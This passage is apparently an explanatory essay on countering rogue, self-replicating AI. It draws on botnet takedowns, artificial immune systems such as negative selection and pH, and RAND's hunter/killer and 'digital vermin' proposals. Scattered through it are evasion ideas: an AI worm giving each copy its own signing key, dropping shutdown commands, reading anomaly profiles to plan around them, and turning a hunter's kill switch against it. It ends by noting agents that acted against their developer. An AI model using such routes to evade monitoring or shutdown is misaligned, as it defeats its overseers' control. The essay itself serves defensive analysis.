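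In 2019 the French gendarmerie removed the Retadup worm from infected computers without requiring consent. Retadup mined cryptocurrency, mostly on Windows computers in Latin America, and most of its control servers were in France. The antivirus company Avast found a flaw in how the worm handled replies from its server. In July the gendarmes replaced the server with their own, which answered each infected computer with a message that made the worm destroy itself, so the removal did not require software that copied itself. By late August they had removed the worm from more than 850,000 computers, most of them outside France.

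In January 2021, police forces in Europe and North America targeted Emotet, a botnet that, like Qakbot, sold access to infected computers. The FBI agent Blair Newman, in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, explains that a foreign police force had replaced a file on one of the botnet's servers with its own. Infected computers downloaded the replacement, which cut them off from the operators at once but did not uninstall Emotet until 25 April. For about three months, owners could therefore use the dormant copy of Emotet to identify computers that needed checking for other malware. The Qakbot uninstaller left no such trace.

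Later American operations widened the range of targets. In May 2023 the FBI disabled Snake, a Russian intelligence spying tool. Dark Reading's *Sprawling Qakbot Malware Takedown Spans 700,000 Infected Machines* (2023) describes how an FBI program called Perseus sent commands that made Snake overwrite its own vital parts. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* concerns home and small-office routers that state-sponsored hackers had added to the KV botnet. People had proposed white worms for these neglected devices. The FBI deleted the malware and blocked its return, but restarting a router removed the block.

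PlugX is a good example of a worm that kept spreading after its operators lost interest in it. One version, which American prosecutors attribute to hackers working for the Chinese government, copied itself onto USB drives and from there to other computers. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia acquired the internet address of an abandoned control server for $7 and found tens of thousands of infected machines contacting it every day. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French police began sending that command in 2024, and the FBI used it to clean about 4,200 computers in the United States, in an operation announced in January 2025. The command does not clean USB drives, so an infected drive can start the infection again even if nobody has used it for a year.

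### What the operators did next

Qakbot's operators appear to have carried on after losing their botnet. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported in October 2023 that people linked to Qakbot had been emailing ransomware and a back door since early August, and that the FBI's operation had not interrupted them. Talos linked the campaign to Qakbot through hidden data in the files, which matched a computer from earlier Qakbot campaigns. It had moderate confidence that the people behind Qakbot were running the new campaign, and believed that the FBI had hit only the control servers and missed the system that sent the emails.

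Qakbot reappeared on 11 December, about three and a half months after the removal. Microsoft found a small phishing campaign against the hospitality industry, in which the sender posed as an IRS employee and attached a file labelled as a Las Vegas guest list.

In May 2025 American prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, a 48-year-old from Moscow, with leading the group. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National and Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted in Long-Running*, the group stopped using a botnet after the takedown and turned to "spam bomb" attacks, tricking companies' employees into granting them access. The indictment alleges such attacks as late as January 2025. The department also filed to keep more than $24 million in cryptocurrency seized from Gallyamov, who was believed to be in Russia and was not in custody.

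Qakbot's return was not a surprise, since two other botnets, Emotet and Trickbot, had come back within about a year of similar operations. Reporters disagree about how far those two recovered. Cimpanu (2023), in *FBI takes down and mass-uninstalls Qakbot botnet*, calls them shadows of their former selves, while ITPro's *Qakbot forced offline, but history suggests it probably won't be forever* describes Emotet as once again among the most widespread malware in the world. Max Gannon, an analyst at the security company Cofense, told ITPro that such groups most often stop because of arrests. He predicted that without arrests, the people behind Qakbot would either take a long time to return or move to other botnets. They did continue, but Qakbot was back within months, and prosecutors say the group took up spam bombs instead of another botnet.

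Removal helps the owners of infected computers even when nobody is arrested. A gang that returns has to infect the computers again, and tricking employees one company at a time is slower than selling access to computers it already controls. But the network company Lumen found that of all the data an infected computer ever sends to Qakbot's servers, about half goes out on the first day and close to 90% by the seventh. So for computers infected months earlier, the FBI probably prevented ransomware attacks more often than data theft.

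### Whether a rogue AI would have a control channel

Each of these operations needed a control channel that somebody could take over and malware that would accept commands from whoever did. Coreflood made this easy. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that the botnet was old and, unlike many newer ones, did not check that commands came from its controllers. With Qakbot, the FBI needed the encryption keys, and Secureworks found that the replacement servers also needed a certificate for signing messages. Without the keys and certificate, the FBI could have cut the infected computers off from their operators but could not have controlled them.

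Some rogue AI systems would be easier to stop than Qakbot. If one depends on a model hosted by an AI company, or on rented computers, the provider can close the account. An AI worm that a criminal launches for profit may also need somewhere to send stolen data, which police could look for. But the worm in the Toronto experiment needed neither a hosted model nor any orders after its launch.

The worm did have another kind of channel, because copies without a GPU acted on replies from copies that had one. In principle, the police could set up a machine that posed as a copy with a GPU, collect the address of every machine that sent it a request, and reply with instructions to shut down. A worm could guard against this by having its copies sign their messages. If they all shared one signing key, the police could take it from any captured machine, but separate keys for each copy would be harder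 to defeat.

Copies that run their own model would be harder still to remove. They need no replies from anyone, and a message telling them to stop might not work, because the model would process it like any other text. Qakbot's developers had built in a shutdown command, but a rogue AI would have little reason to keep one. The model that Anthropic's researchers ran across 15 television boxes is an intermediate case. The boxes had to exchange data constantly to run it, so investigators could use one captured box to find the others, but they might still be unable to clean them.

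A partial removal would also achieve less against a rogue AI than against Qakbot. Qakbot's developers could rebuild the botnet no matter what the FBI did to the infected computers, whereas a rogue AI with nobody behind it exists only on the machines that run it, so removing every copy would end it. But a single surviving copy of a self-replicating AI could start again, while a copy of Qakbot that the uninstaller missed was almost harmless. The police would therefore have to know that they had reached every copy. In 2011, the Justice Department told the court that it did not know how many computers Coreflood had infected, even though it controlled the botnet's servers.

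## The case for an immune system in every machine

Defensive software that is already installed on a machine does not have to find the machine, break into it or wait for it to contact a server. Supporters of this approach would give every computer its own defences, with the owner's consent, which would learn what is normal on that computer and react to anything else. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, a 1994 design from IBM, Kephart compares this with how people fight off colds. He writes that humans would not have survived as a species if a central agency had to find and distribute a cure for every new strain, yet antivirus companies were defending computers this way.

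An immune system on each machine avoids several problems with counter-worms and forced uninstalls. The owner has agreed to the program and can switch it off, and a mistake on one machine does not spread to others. The program looks for abnormal behaviour, so it might catch a worm that nobody has seen before. Its main weakness is that somebody has to install it. The neglected routers and servers that prompted the case for counter-worms would go without it unless manufacturers built it in. Even that would not help devices people already own.

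### Negative selection

The body makes T cells, a kind of white blood cell, with partly random receptors. Some of these receptors would bind to the body's own proteins, so an organ called the thymus destroys the cells that carry them and releases the rest. Immunologists call this negative selection. If a released cell later binds to something, it has probably found an intruder.

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, turned this into a method for noticing changes to a file:

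1. Cut the file into strings of equal length.
2. Generate random strings of the same length and discard any that match a string from the file.
3. Keep the rest as detectors and compare them with the file at regular intervals. If a detector ever matches, something has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in at least *r* consecutive positions. Suppose the protected strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and *r* is 2. The program discards the candidate 1000 because its last three digits agree with those of 0000. The candidate 1101 matches none of the four and becomes a detector. If a virus later changes 0111 to 0101, the detector and the altered string agree in their last three digits, and the program reports a change.

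The method requires no knowledge of any virus. Each machine also generates its own detectors, so a virus writer who finds a way past one machine's set may still fail on the next. But the file has to be clean at the start and should rarely change afterwards. The method does not detect deletions, and a match does not show whether the file or the detectors changed.

### How many detectors a machine needs

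Let *p* be the probability that a detector matches a random string. One detector misses a random foreign string with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* detectors all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to e^(−*pN*) when *p* is small. If the owner will accept a probability *q* of missing the string, the number of detectors is

*N* = −ln(*q*) / *p*

The amount of protected data does not appear in this formula, so in principle the same few detectors could guard a file of any size. The difficulty lies in finding them. A random candidate survives only if it matches none of the *s* protected strings, which has probability (1 − *p*)^*s*. To end up with *N* detectors, the program therefore has to try about

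*N* / (1 − *p*)^*s*

candidates.

Forrest and her colleagues mostly used 32-bit strings and counted two strings as a match if they agreed on eight bits in a row. For two random strings, a run of eight can start at the first bit, with probability 1/256, or at any of the next 24 bits if the bit before it disagrees, with probability 1/512 each. These add up to 13/256, or about 0.051. The exact probability of a match is slightly lower, 0.0502, because the sum counts pairs of strings with two separate runs twice.

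For *q* = 0.1, a one-in-ten chance of a miss, the first formula gives 46 detectors. With 100 protected strings, only about one candidate in 170 survives, so finding 46 detectors takes about 7,900 candidates. (The approximate value of *p* gives about 8,300.)

That would be a trivial amount of work, except that 100 strings of 32 bits are only 400 bytes of data. Each extra string multiplies the number of candidates by about 1.05, so the work doubles with every 13 or 14 strings. Forrest and colleagues checked this on random data, always with 46 detectors, and averaged 1,000 trials for each size:

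| Protected strings | Candidates predicted | Candidates needed | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69 | 69 | 8.5% |
| 32 | 239 | 240 | 9.9% |
| 64 | 1,243 | 1,253 | 12.4% |
| 96 | 6,458 | 6,618 | 13.0% |
| 128 | 33,561 | 34,915 | 15.7% |

The formula predicts the number of candidate detectors well. It is less accurate for the miss rate, which it predicted would stay at 9.4%. One likely reason is that the surviving detectors all had to avoid the same strings, so they resemble one another and their coverage overlaps. The formula also predicts that one kilobyte of random data would need about 25 million candidates, and four kilobytes more than 10^24.

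A stricter matching rule reduces the number of candidates needed. That number is lowest when *p* is about 1/*s*, and it then grows only in proportion to the data, at roughly six candidates per protected string. But a stricter detector catches less, so the machine needs about 2.3 detectors per protected string, which take up more than twice as much space as the data they protect.

Real programs were easier to protect than random data because their code repeats itself. One test used a small DOS program of 655 strings and counted nine agreeing bits as a match. The formula predicts that producing ten detectors would take around 100 million candidates, but the team needed only 7,274. Those ten detectors caught a virus called Timid in all 100 trials, and even two detectors caught it 73% of the time. Timid is an easy target, though, because it adds 300 bytes to the file. When the team instead changed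 a single symbol in a program, 100 detectors caught the change 76% of the time.

Machines in a group also need fewer detectors each. If a worm makes the same change on ten machines with five detectors each, the chance that at least one machine detects it is slightly higher than for a single machine with 46 detectors. The other machines benefit only if the one that detects the change alerts them.

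In 1996, *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection* added two faster ways of generating detectors and described "holes", foreign strings that no detector can catch. The discarded candidate 1000 in the earlier example is a hole. It begins like 1011 and ends like 0000, so any detector that matched it would also match one of those two. A virus built from pieces of the file it infects would go unnoticed. Forrest and her colleagues thought such a virus would be very difficult to write in practice, and suggested cutting the data into strings of a different length on each machine to make it even harder.

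### Whether negative selection can handle real data

Other researchers tried negative selection on network traffic and got poor results. Kim and Bentley, in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System*, report a "severe scaling problem" and conclude that the method is better suited to filtering out bad detectors than to producing good ones. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert (2005), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection defined over Hamming Shape-Space*, call the principle "not appropriate and not applicable" for detecting network intrusions.

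One attempt to avoid the heavy computation replaced strings with lists of numbers. Each event, such as a network connection, becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Each detector is a sphere that covers part of the space away from the normal points. On a data set with 41 dimensions, this version caught only 1–2% of the anomalies. It raised no false alarms, but the test included the normal data it had learned from.

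Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems*, blame the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. A circle of radius 1 centred on a square with sides of length 1 covers the whole square. In 41 dimensions, a sphere of radius 1 has only about 1.4 billionths of the volume of a cube with sides of length 1, while a sphere of radius 3 has 51 billion times the cube's volume. Because the volume is so sensitive to the radius, it is hard to tell how much of the cube a few overlapping spheres cover.

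The algorithm was supposed to stop once its spheres covered 80% of the cube, but it estimated the coverage from only five random points. At 90% confidence, a sample that small guarantees an estimate only to within about 65 percentage points. On average, the algorithm stopped after 1.4 detectors. A larger sample would help, but Stibor and colleagues' more basic objection is that in high dimensions, the space of abnormal events is vastly larger than the space of normal ones, so it makes more sense to model the normal ones directly.

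Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) also found in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?* that this version needed examples of both normal and abnormal events to become accurate. That removes much of its appeal, since the point was to learn from normal data alone. The one-class support vector machine, a standard statistical method, needed only normal examples.

The geometric objection does not apply to strings, where the exponential running time came from generating detectors one at a time. A single pattern can stand for many strings. The web page *Negative Selection Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Johannes Textor, gives the pattern 1\*\*\*1, which matches all eight five-digit binary strings that begin and end with 1. In *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, Elberfeld and Textor showed how to build a compressed form of the whole detector set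 in polynomial rather than exponential time. Their later paper, *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, also gave a faster way to check strings against the detectors.

By this time many researchers had dismissed negative selection as uncompetitive, Textor (2012) writes in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*. The study was the first to evaluate the faster algorithms, and it used 14 data sets. Lucassen says in a bachelor's thesis, *Weighted Negative Selection*, that the method can now compete with others at detecting anomalies.

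So the objection about computing resources no longer holds for strings, but the solution makes negative selection less distinctive. Suppose each detector checks one short stretch of a string, and the machine has every possible detector. A string then counts as foreign exactly when it contains a stretch that never occurs at that position in the protected data. A program could get the same answer by storing the stretches that do occur, which is close to what the critics recommended. If every machine has the complete set of detectors, machines with the same data and settings also have the same holes.

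### Learning how a program behaves

Forrest's own group had started storing normal patterns years earlier, when it turned from files to running programs. A program can do damage only when it runs, and it does so through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, for example, or start another program. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) recorded the calls a program makes in normal use and noted which calls followed which, and how far apart, within a short window. They then checked new recordings for combinations they had not seen in normal use.

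Their main test was sendmail, a complicated mail program with several known weaknesses. They wrote 112 messages to cover as many of its normal uses as possible. Sendmail made more than 1.5 million system calls while handling them, but with a window of six calls, these yielded only about 1,500 distinct entries, nearly all within the first 3,000 calls. Other programs looked quite different, with 5–32% of their sequences abnormal by sendmail's standard.

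Attacks were harder to tell apart from normal use. With a window of eleven calls, successful attacks on sendmail and a printing program produced between 0.3% and 5.3% abnormal sequences. A set-up error that kept two mail accounts forwarding a message to each other produced 2.3%, more than some of the attacks. The method could therefore detect unusual behavior but could not reliably determine whether it was an attack.

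The 1996 experiments also did not measure the false-alarm rate on real mail, because all the normal messages were artificial. That rate matters because attacks are rare, so even a low rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, added recordings from people's everyday use. Hofmeyr and Forrest (1999) also built LISYS, a version that monitored network traffic.

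### Slowing suspect programs down

If every alarm goes to an administrator, most will wait a long time for an answer, but letting the computer kill suspect programs by itself means that some false alarms will do real damage. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes a compromise called pH, a modification of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. pH monitors every running program and delays the system calls of any program that behaves strangely.

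The delay doubles with each abnormal call among the program's last 128. At the setting Somayaji and Forrest used in their tests, one abnormal call delays each call by 0.08 seconds, four delay it by 0.64 seconds and ten by about 41 seconds. A program that makes a single abnormal call hardly slows down and returns to full speed after 128 normal calls, while one that keeps making them almost stops. The two researchers did not expect to eliminate false alarms, so they tried to limit the disruption false alarms caused.

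pH can also refuse to let a suspect program start another program. The researchers tested both responses against three attacks that give an intruder full control of a machine:

- **A hidden password in a remote-login program.** Delays slowed the intruder's connection but did not prevent it. Refusing to start new programs did.
- **A buffer overflow**, in which the attacker sends more data than the login program has room for and so gets it to run the attacker's code. The results were the same.
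- **A flaw in the Linux kernel**, which the attacker exploited through sendmail. Refusing to start programs made no difference, but the delays lasted at least two hours, which would stop most attackers.

pH stopped all three attacks without any description of them in advance. Three attacks are too few to estimate a success rate, though, and the researchers had trained pH on the login program with logins they made themselves. pH made simple system calls several times slower, but compiling the Linux kernel, a large job, took only about 4% longer.

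Somayaji and Forrest also ran pH on their own computers. Programs with a narrow job, such as login and sendmail, settled into a stable pattern within a day or two. Large programs such as Emacs and the Netscape browser tended not to settle, so pH never delayed them and so did not protect them. The program that controls the display caused the worst problems. It seemed to settle quickly but then behaved differently when the user did something new, and the resulting delay could freeze the whole session.

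An attacker could also exploit pH itself, either by provoking a useful program into behaving oddly so that pH slows it down, or by gradually training pH to accept an intrusion as normal.

### IBM's digital immune system

Kephart thought a computer immune system would have to do more than recognise what was foreign. The body can usually treat anything unfamiliar as harmful because its chemistry is stable. But people install and update software all the time, so a computer has to assume a new program is harmless unless there is evidence otherwise. He argued that a false positive can do more harm than a virus, because people delete good programs, lose hours of work and may give up on antivirus software.

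The immunologist Polly Matzinger made a similar point about the body in the same year. According to her danger theory, the immune system responds to signs of damage rather than to foreignness, which would help explain why it tolerates food. Some computer scientists later proposed detectors that wait for signs of trouble, such as unusual memory or disk activity. These detectors should produce fewer false positives, but they would have little to react to when malware sits quietly on a router until its operator needs it.

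IBM treated a change to a program as grounds for investigation. One of its tests could detect viruses that were not yet known. To stay hidden, a virus has to let the infected program run normally, so it usually keeps all of the program's original code. IBM's software stored a fingerprint of less than 100 bytes for each program. When a program changed, the software tried to rebuild the original from the new version. If it succeeded, a virus was almost certainly responsible, because an ordinary update does not preserve all of the old version. IBM introduced the test in 1994 and had received no confirmed reports of false positives by 1997. The test works only if the software stored the program's fingerprint before the infection.

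When the software found something suspicious that no known virus could explain, the rest of the process ran as follows:

1. The customer's computer sends a sample to IBM's laboratory, after the administrator has checked it for confidential material or agreed to automatic sending.
2. The laboratory runs the sample next to decoys, programs that exist only to become infected, and opens, copies and runs them to attract the virus.
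3. It compares the infected decoys with the originals to work out how the virus attaches itself and how to undo the damage.
4. It chooses a signature, a short sequence of bytes that occurs in every copy of the virus and is very unlikely to occur in legitimate software.
5. It tests the signature and the repair, then sends both to the customer and adds them to the updates for everyone else.

IBM was already using much of this in its laboratory in 1994. Kephart reports that over three years the system had captured samples of more than 2,000 viruses and extracted signatures for about 1,500, and that IBM kept up with new viruses with one expert working on them half-time. Some competitors employed a dozen or more.

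The company first showed the whole system publicly in October 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). By then the system took less than two minutes to produce a cure for most viruses that infect program files, and about five minutes for those that spread in documents. However, the software on customers' machines recognised only about 65% of new document viruses as suspicious, compared with about 99% of the file viruses likely to spread.

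Symantec brought the technology to market, announcing it in May 1999 (Bekker, 1999, *Symantec Releases Digital Immune System*). CFO describes a later corporate version of Norton AntiVirus that typically delivered a cure in under an hour. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* gives the best comparison with human analysts. In March 1999, Symantec's staff took six hours to produce a cure for Melissa, a document virus that spread by email, while IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes.

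Analysing samples turned out to be easier to automate than handling the volume of them. The IBM researcher David Chess said that "the stuff you would think would be the rocket science wasn't the hardest part." During an epidemic, customers can send in a thousand times as many samples as usual. IBM therefore put gateways in front of the laboratory. These answered at once if they recognised a sample, and held duplicates of anything already under analysis.

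The finished system was also less like an immune system than Kephart's comparison suggests. Each computer did its own sensing but depended on a central laboratory for the cure, much as people with a cold would depend on his imaginary agency. IBM had practical reasons for this, including the computing power the analysis required and the risk of putting a library of infected files on every PC.

Kephart's most ambitious idea was a "kill signal". A computer that found an infection would clean itself and send the virus's signature and repair instructions to its neighbours. Any infected neighbour would do the same, while an uninfected one would store the information and send nothing. The signal would follow the virus's path and die out once it reached only clean machines. Like a counter-worm, the cure would copy itself, but it would act only on machines whose owners had installed the immune system.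 In 1994 IBM had only modelled the idea, and Kephart had not yet settled how to stop false signals caused by false positives, bugs or attackers.

An AI worm would be hard for IBM's design to handle. The laboratory's method works only if a virus readily infects decoys and every copy contains the same sequence of bytes. The Palisade copies varied from one machine to the next, and a signature taken from their model files would also flag everyone using the same model legitimately.

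### Immune systems for AI agents

The newest designs put the immune system inside an AI agent. An attacker can plant false notes in an agent's memory, tamper with its tools or abuse the channels through which it communicates with other agents. The Agent-Native Immune System paper argues that training a model to behave well does not prevent this, because an attacker can hijack a well-behaved model while it runs. The paper compares training to a constitution and the immune system to the police who enforce it.

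Their design has six layers. One isolates the agent from its surroundings without relying on the model's judgement, rather like the skin, which the tutorial *Artificial Immune Systems* lists among the body's physical barriers. Other parts work within the agent's reasoning. The designers also propose "vaccines" against particular attacks, and they consider vaccines that change the model's weights more robust than those that don't. A monitoring system would update the vaccines as new attacks appear.

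So far this is a proposal. The designers list their contributions as an architecture, a classification of attacks and defences, a concept for the monitoring system and a theoretical distinction between alignment and immunity. They also suggest that the field measure an "autoimmunity rate", which is how often the system interferes with an agent that is doing nothing wrong. By contrast, Forrest's group measured misses on real programs in the 1990s, and Somayaji and Forrest stopped real attacks on a working computer.

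Those older measurements suggest that the autoimmunity rate could be a serious problem. pH worked best on programs that do the same few things every day and could not settle on a normal pattern for a web browser. An agent that books a flight in the morning and rewrites a database in the afternoon is more like the browser. An attacker who takes over the agent's reasoning may also take over the layers inside it. The Toronto researchers had the same worry about their worm, so they enforced its limits from outside. The isolating layer seems the safest part of the design because it is also outside the agent's reasoning.

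An immune system of this kind protects an agent whose owner wants it protected. A rogue AI running on machines it has broken into can leave out the immune system, and the design does not cover chasing the AI on those machines. Some people would give that job to roaming AI defenders.

Defences on the machines that a rogue AI tries to enter are more promising. An AI worm that breaks into a web server through a newly discovered weakness will often make the server do something it has never done before, such as open a command line. pH blocked two of the three attacks it was tested against at about this point, when the attacked program tried to start another program. But pH stored its profiles where any user of the machine could read them, and Somayaji and Forrest warned that an attacker could use them to design a less noticeable attack. In 2000 that would have taken a skilled person some time.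 An AI worm with access to the machine could presumably read the profile and plan around it before doing anything unusual.

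## The case for sending AI agents after rogue AI

An AI worm that gets onto a machine can study the defences there and plan around them. Some people would send other AI systems after it, because those can also plan and can follow it from machine to machine.

Supporters of this approach predict that by the time a rogue AI escapes, companies, governments and private users will be running an enormous number of other AI systems, most of which will do what their owners want. The rogue AI will have to steal its computing power and hide from the people it steals from. The other systems will run on paid-for hardware and can work in the open, so they can share what they find, ask for more machines and call the police. Supporters therefore expect the rogue AI to be outnumbered and short of resources from its first day.

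A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an economic reason to expect most AI agents that copy themselves to be on our side. Fraud, theft and hacking make up a small part of the economy compared with honest trade. If that stays true, most of these agents will be ones that people are glad to do business with.

### Arguments that the defenders would win

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the boldest version of the argument in a Facebook post, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). LeCun thought it very unlikely that anyone would build a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI). If someone did, he wrote, people would only have to build a specialised AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI". Given equal computing resources, he expected the specialist to win, just as a $30 toy can already beat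 most of us at chess. The specialist would put all its resources into the fight, while its opponent would also have to use some on taking over the world.

LeCun labelled the post "not being really serious", so it would be unfair to hold him to the details. Muehlhauser assumed that the label applied to the specialist AI and did not respond to that part. But LeCun returned to the idea in a 2019 debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, comparing defensive AI systems to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

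The chess comparison is weak because a chess program plays by fixed rules, while a hunter has to work on unfamiliar machines against a program that may look different on each one. The Toronto worm needed a general-purpose language model for that kind of work, and a hunter chasing it would probably need one too.

The argument about divided attention can also favour the rogue. A rogue AI that only copies itself isn't also trying to take over the world, while the hunter has to check that it has the right target, avoid breaking the machine and leave when it has finished. A participant in the LessWrong discussion expects replicators that serve no useful purpose to outcompete defensive ones, other things being equal, because the defenders have to spend effort on their job as well as on surviving. If that is right, the optimists' case depends on the defenders having more resources than the rogues.

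Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar proposal with a much gloomier outlook. In *Import AI 467*, an August 2026 issue of his newsletter, he discussed the Toronto worm and predicted an internet full of attacking and defending agents, some of them using other people's machines to keep running, beyond human control. He wrote that this "may mean" people need to release their own agents to act as white blood cells. He described this as something people might be forced to do, and did not say that it would work or what the agents would do on the machines they reached.

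Nouri (2025) is more hopeful. In *To defend against malicious AI*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he argues that the United States relies too much on restricting chip exports and on AI companies' own safeguards, neither of which can stop a determined person from misusing an openly available model. He wants the government to fund a "digital immune system" of AI models, trained on both normal activity and known attacks, that would respond before anyone noticed a problem. One such model, built into a power grid's control system, might spot unfamiliar code running at a substation before the code damaged equipment. Banks already use simpler models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds.

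Nouri's defenders would stay inside the systems they protect, whose operators would have chosen to install them. His article therefore supports putting an immune system in every machine more strongly than it supports sending agents across the internet. He also insists that operators harden these models against tampering, because they would sit deep inside critical infrastructure. Tampering is a greater worry for a roaming agent, which would have to run on machines that its opponent may already control.

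### Whether defenders would have a white blood cell's advantages

The LessWrong post concerns rogue agents that don't need their own copy of a model. Agents such as OpenClaw consist mainly of a few text files, which open-source software passes to a language model. Such an agent can spread by copying only these files, instead of a hundred gigabytes of weights, but it depends on outside services for its model.

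One reader suggested that an immune system would be easy to add, since anyone can start an agent of this kind and could just as easily start a friendly one. Another participant doubted the analogy. White blood cells are privileged because the rest of the body recognises and works with them, but a friendly agent on the internet would have no such standing by default. A defender that opened accounts, rented servers and copied itself would look to a hosting company much like the agent it was hunting.

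The participants then discussed how to give defenders some standing:

- **A password** would be simple, but somebody would probably leak it.
- **A signed pass** would name one particular agent and carry a time stamp. A recognised organisation would sign it with a private key, and the agent would shut itself down when the pass expired.
- **A known location** could serve as proof of identity, if the agent could show that it was running on a security agency's own servers.
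- **Human support** might be privilege enough, with people supplying money and computing power to the defenders while cutting off the rogues.

The signed pass looks the most practical. It resembles the signatures that Wifatch required on its commands and has the same weakness, since somebody might steal the key. An expiry date limits the damage from a stolen pass, though a shorter lifetime makes every defender renew more often. The larger problem is that a pass helps only where somebody checks it, which a hosting company could do but a neglected router would not. A rogue AI that saw the pass would also learn which agent was hunting it.

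Hosting companies and model providers are also in the best position to find this kind of rogue. A roaming defender cannot read a suspect agent's files, so it has to judge by behaviour, which these companies see far more of than anyone else. They might notice an agent that opens accounts automatically, uses throwaway email addresses and copies files to new servers. Some legitimate software and the bot farms that write fake product reviews do much the same, so false positives are likely. But a company that identifies a replicator can close its account without sending a hunter. The case for hunters is therefore strongest against a rogue AI that runs its own model on stolen machines.

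### RAND's two designs

The American research organisation RAND has published the most careful discussion of hunters for that purpose. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers only the most extreme case, in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens imminent catastrophe. He looks for measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice, so he excludes local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre.

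Two of his three options would do enormous damage. One is to set off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and nuclear powers might mistake detonations over other countries for the start of a war. The other is to shut down the internet. That would at best contain the rogue AI, and people would still have to remove it without the internet.

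The third option is to release AI tools, and Vermeer describes two kinds. Digital vermin would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A hunter/killer AI would spread to infected systems and remove the rogue from them. He thinks these tools more likely to work than the other options but calls them highly speculative, and he sets out what each would have to be able to do:

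| | Digital vermin | Hunter/killer AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Getting in** | Hack into new systems, stay there and run its own processes | The same |
| **Beating the rogue** | Modify itself enough to settle in new environments and compete for computing power | Disrupt, contain or remove an adaptable opponent that has a lot of computing power |
| **Staying under control** | Ideally, contain a kill switch for use after the crisis | Remain under human control, or reliably act as people would want |

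Vermeer considers the first requirement achievable because, if a rogue AI can break into machines all over the world, people presumably know how to build a system with the same skill. That is reasonable, but the rogue AI will have reached those machines first and may have fixed the vulnerability it used. Vermeer acknowledges that his digital vermin would fail on machines that the rogue AI had secured against them.

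Vermeer credits the idea of digital vermin to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, whose original version had digital organisms escaping from a simulation into real computers. Vermeer would release them on purpose, as one might introduce a pest into an ecosystem that a single species had taken over. He compares them to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting new processes until the computer has no capacity left. He also compares them to malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, except that the vermin's calculations would be useless.

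Like any worm, a rogue AI spreads only while *np*, the average number of new copies that each copy makes, is above one. Halving its computing power would roughly halve *n*, the number of attempts per copy, if the model's reasoning is the slow part of each attempt. A rogue with *np* at 1.5 would fall to 0.75 and start to die out. But this works only where somebody is shutting copies down, because a copy on an unattended machine would still make the same number of attempts, just over twice the time.

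Vermin might do better by filling up memory, because a large model runs very slowly, or not at all, when its weights do not fit. However, a rogue AI with administrator control could end the vermin's processes, so the vermin would have to keep changing faster than the rogue could respond. Vermeer doubts they could do this against a sufficiently capable rogue. The machine's owner would also lose the computing power, which might matter a great deal if the owner were a hospital.

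A hunter/killer AI would deal with unattended machines more directly, by removing the copies itself. Vermeer lists what it has to achieve but not how. It would presumably need to recognise the rogue in whatever form it took on each machine, stop it, and prevent its return, which might mean changing passwords and closing security holes on strangers' systems.

### Strength against control

Vermeer describes both designs as tool AI, meaning specialised models with little or no freedom to choose what they do. This is hard to reconcile with his requirements that digital vermin rewrite themselves and evolve, and that a hunter/killer AI outwit an opponent that adapts to it.

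Vermeer suspects that the second and third requirements for a hunter/killer AI may be incompatible. A hunter that has to stay within limits may lose to a rogue AI that has none, but a hunter as independent as the rogue could become a second problem. Another AI could supervise the hunter, although he thinks this might also leave the hunter too constrained to win.

A rogue AI might find a kill switch in the software sent after it and use it against that software. This is partly why Vermeer treats a kill switch as optional for digital vermin. He discusses only vermin, but a stop command in a hunter/killer AI would create the same weakness. The FBI removed Qakbot by sending the malware a shutdown command that its own developers had built in. A hunter that obeyed only signed commands would be safer, as long as nobody stole the signing key and the rogue AI could not rewrite the code that checked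 signatures.

The hunter could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices, getting past the defences on each one. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the limits that people place on the hunter, provided that more computing power does make an AI more capable.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports an experiment in which Anthropic compared groups of cooperating agents with agents working alone. Both found similar numbers of software vulnerabilities once Anthropic allowed for how much text the models had processed. This suggests that the total amount of computing matters more than how many agents share it. Anderson adds that coordination probably helps more in real attacks than it did in this test, because many agents working at once can do more before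 anyone responds.

Running a hunter from a data centre could also make it easier to control. The model could stay there and send commands to small programs on the infected machines, much as copies of the Toronto worm without a GPU relied on copies that had one. Switching off the data centre would then leave those programs without commands. But the hunter would need a working connection to every machine, and the rogue AI could try to cut it. Vermeer suggests shutting down the internet after using the AI tools, and a shutdown would also disable this kind of hunter.

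The arguments above depend on the rogue AI running on stolen hardware outside its developer's systems. But in July 2026, hundreds of agents acted against their developer's wishes while running on computers the developer provided.

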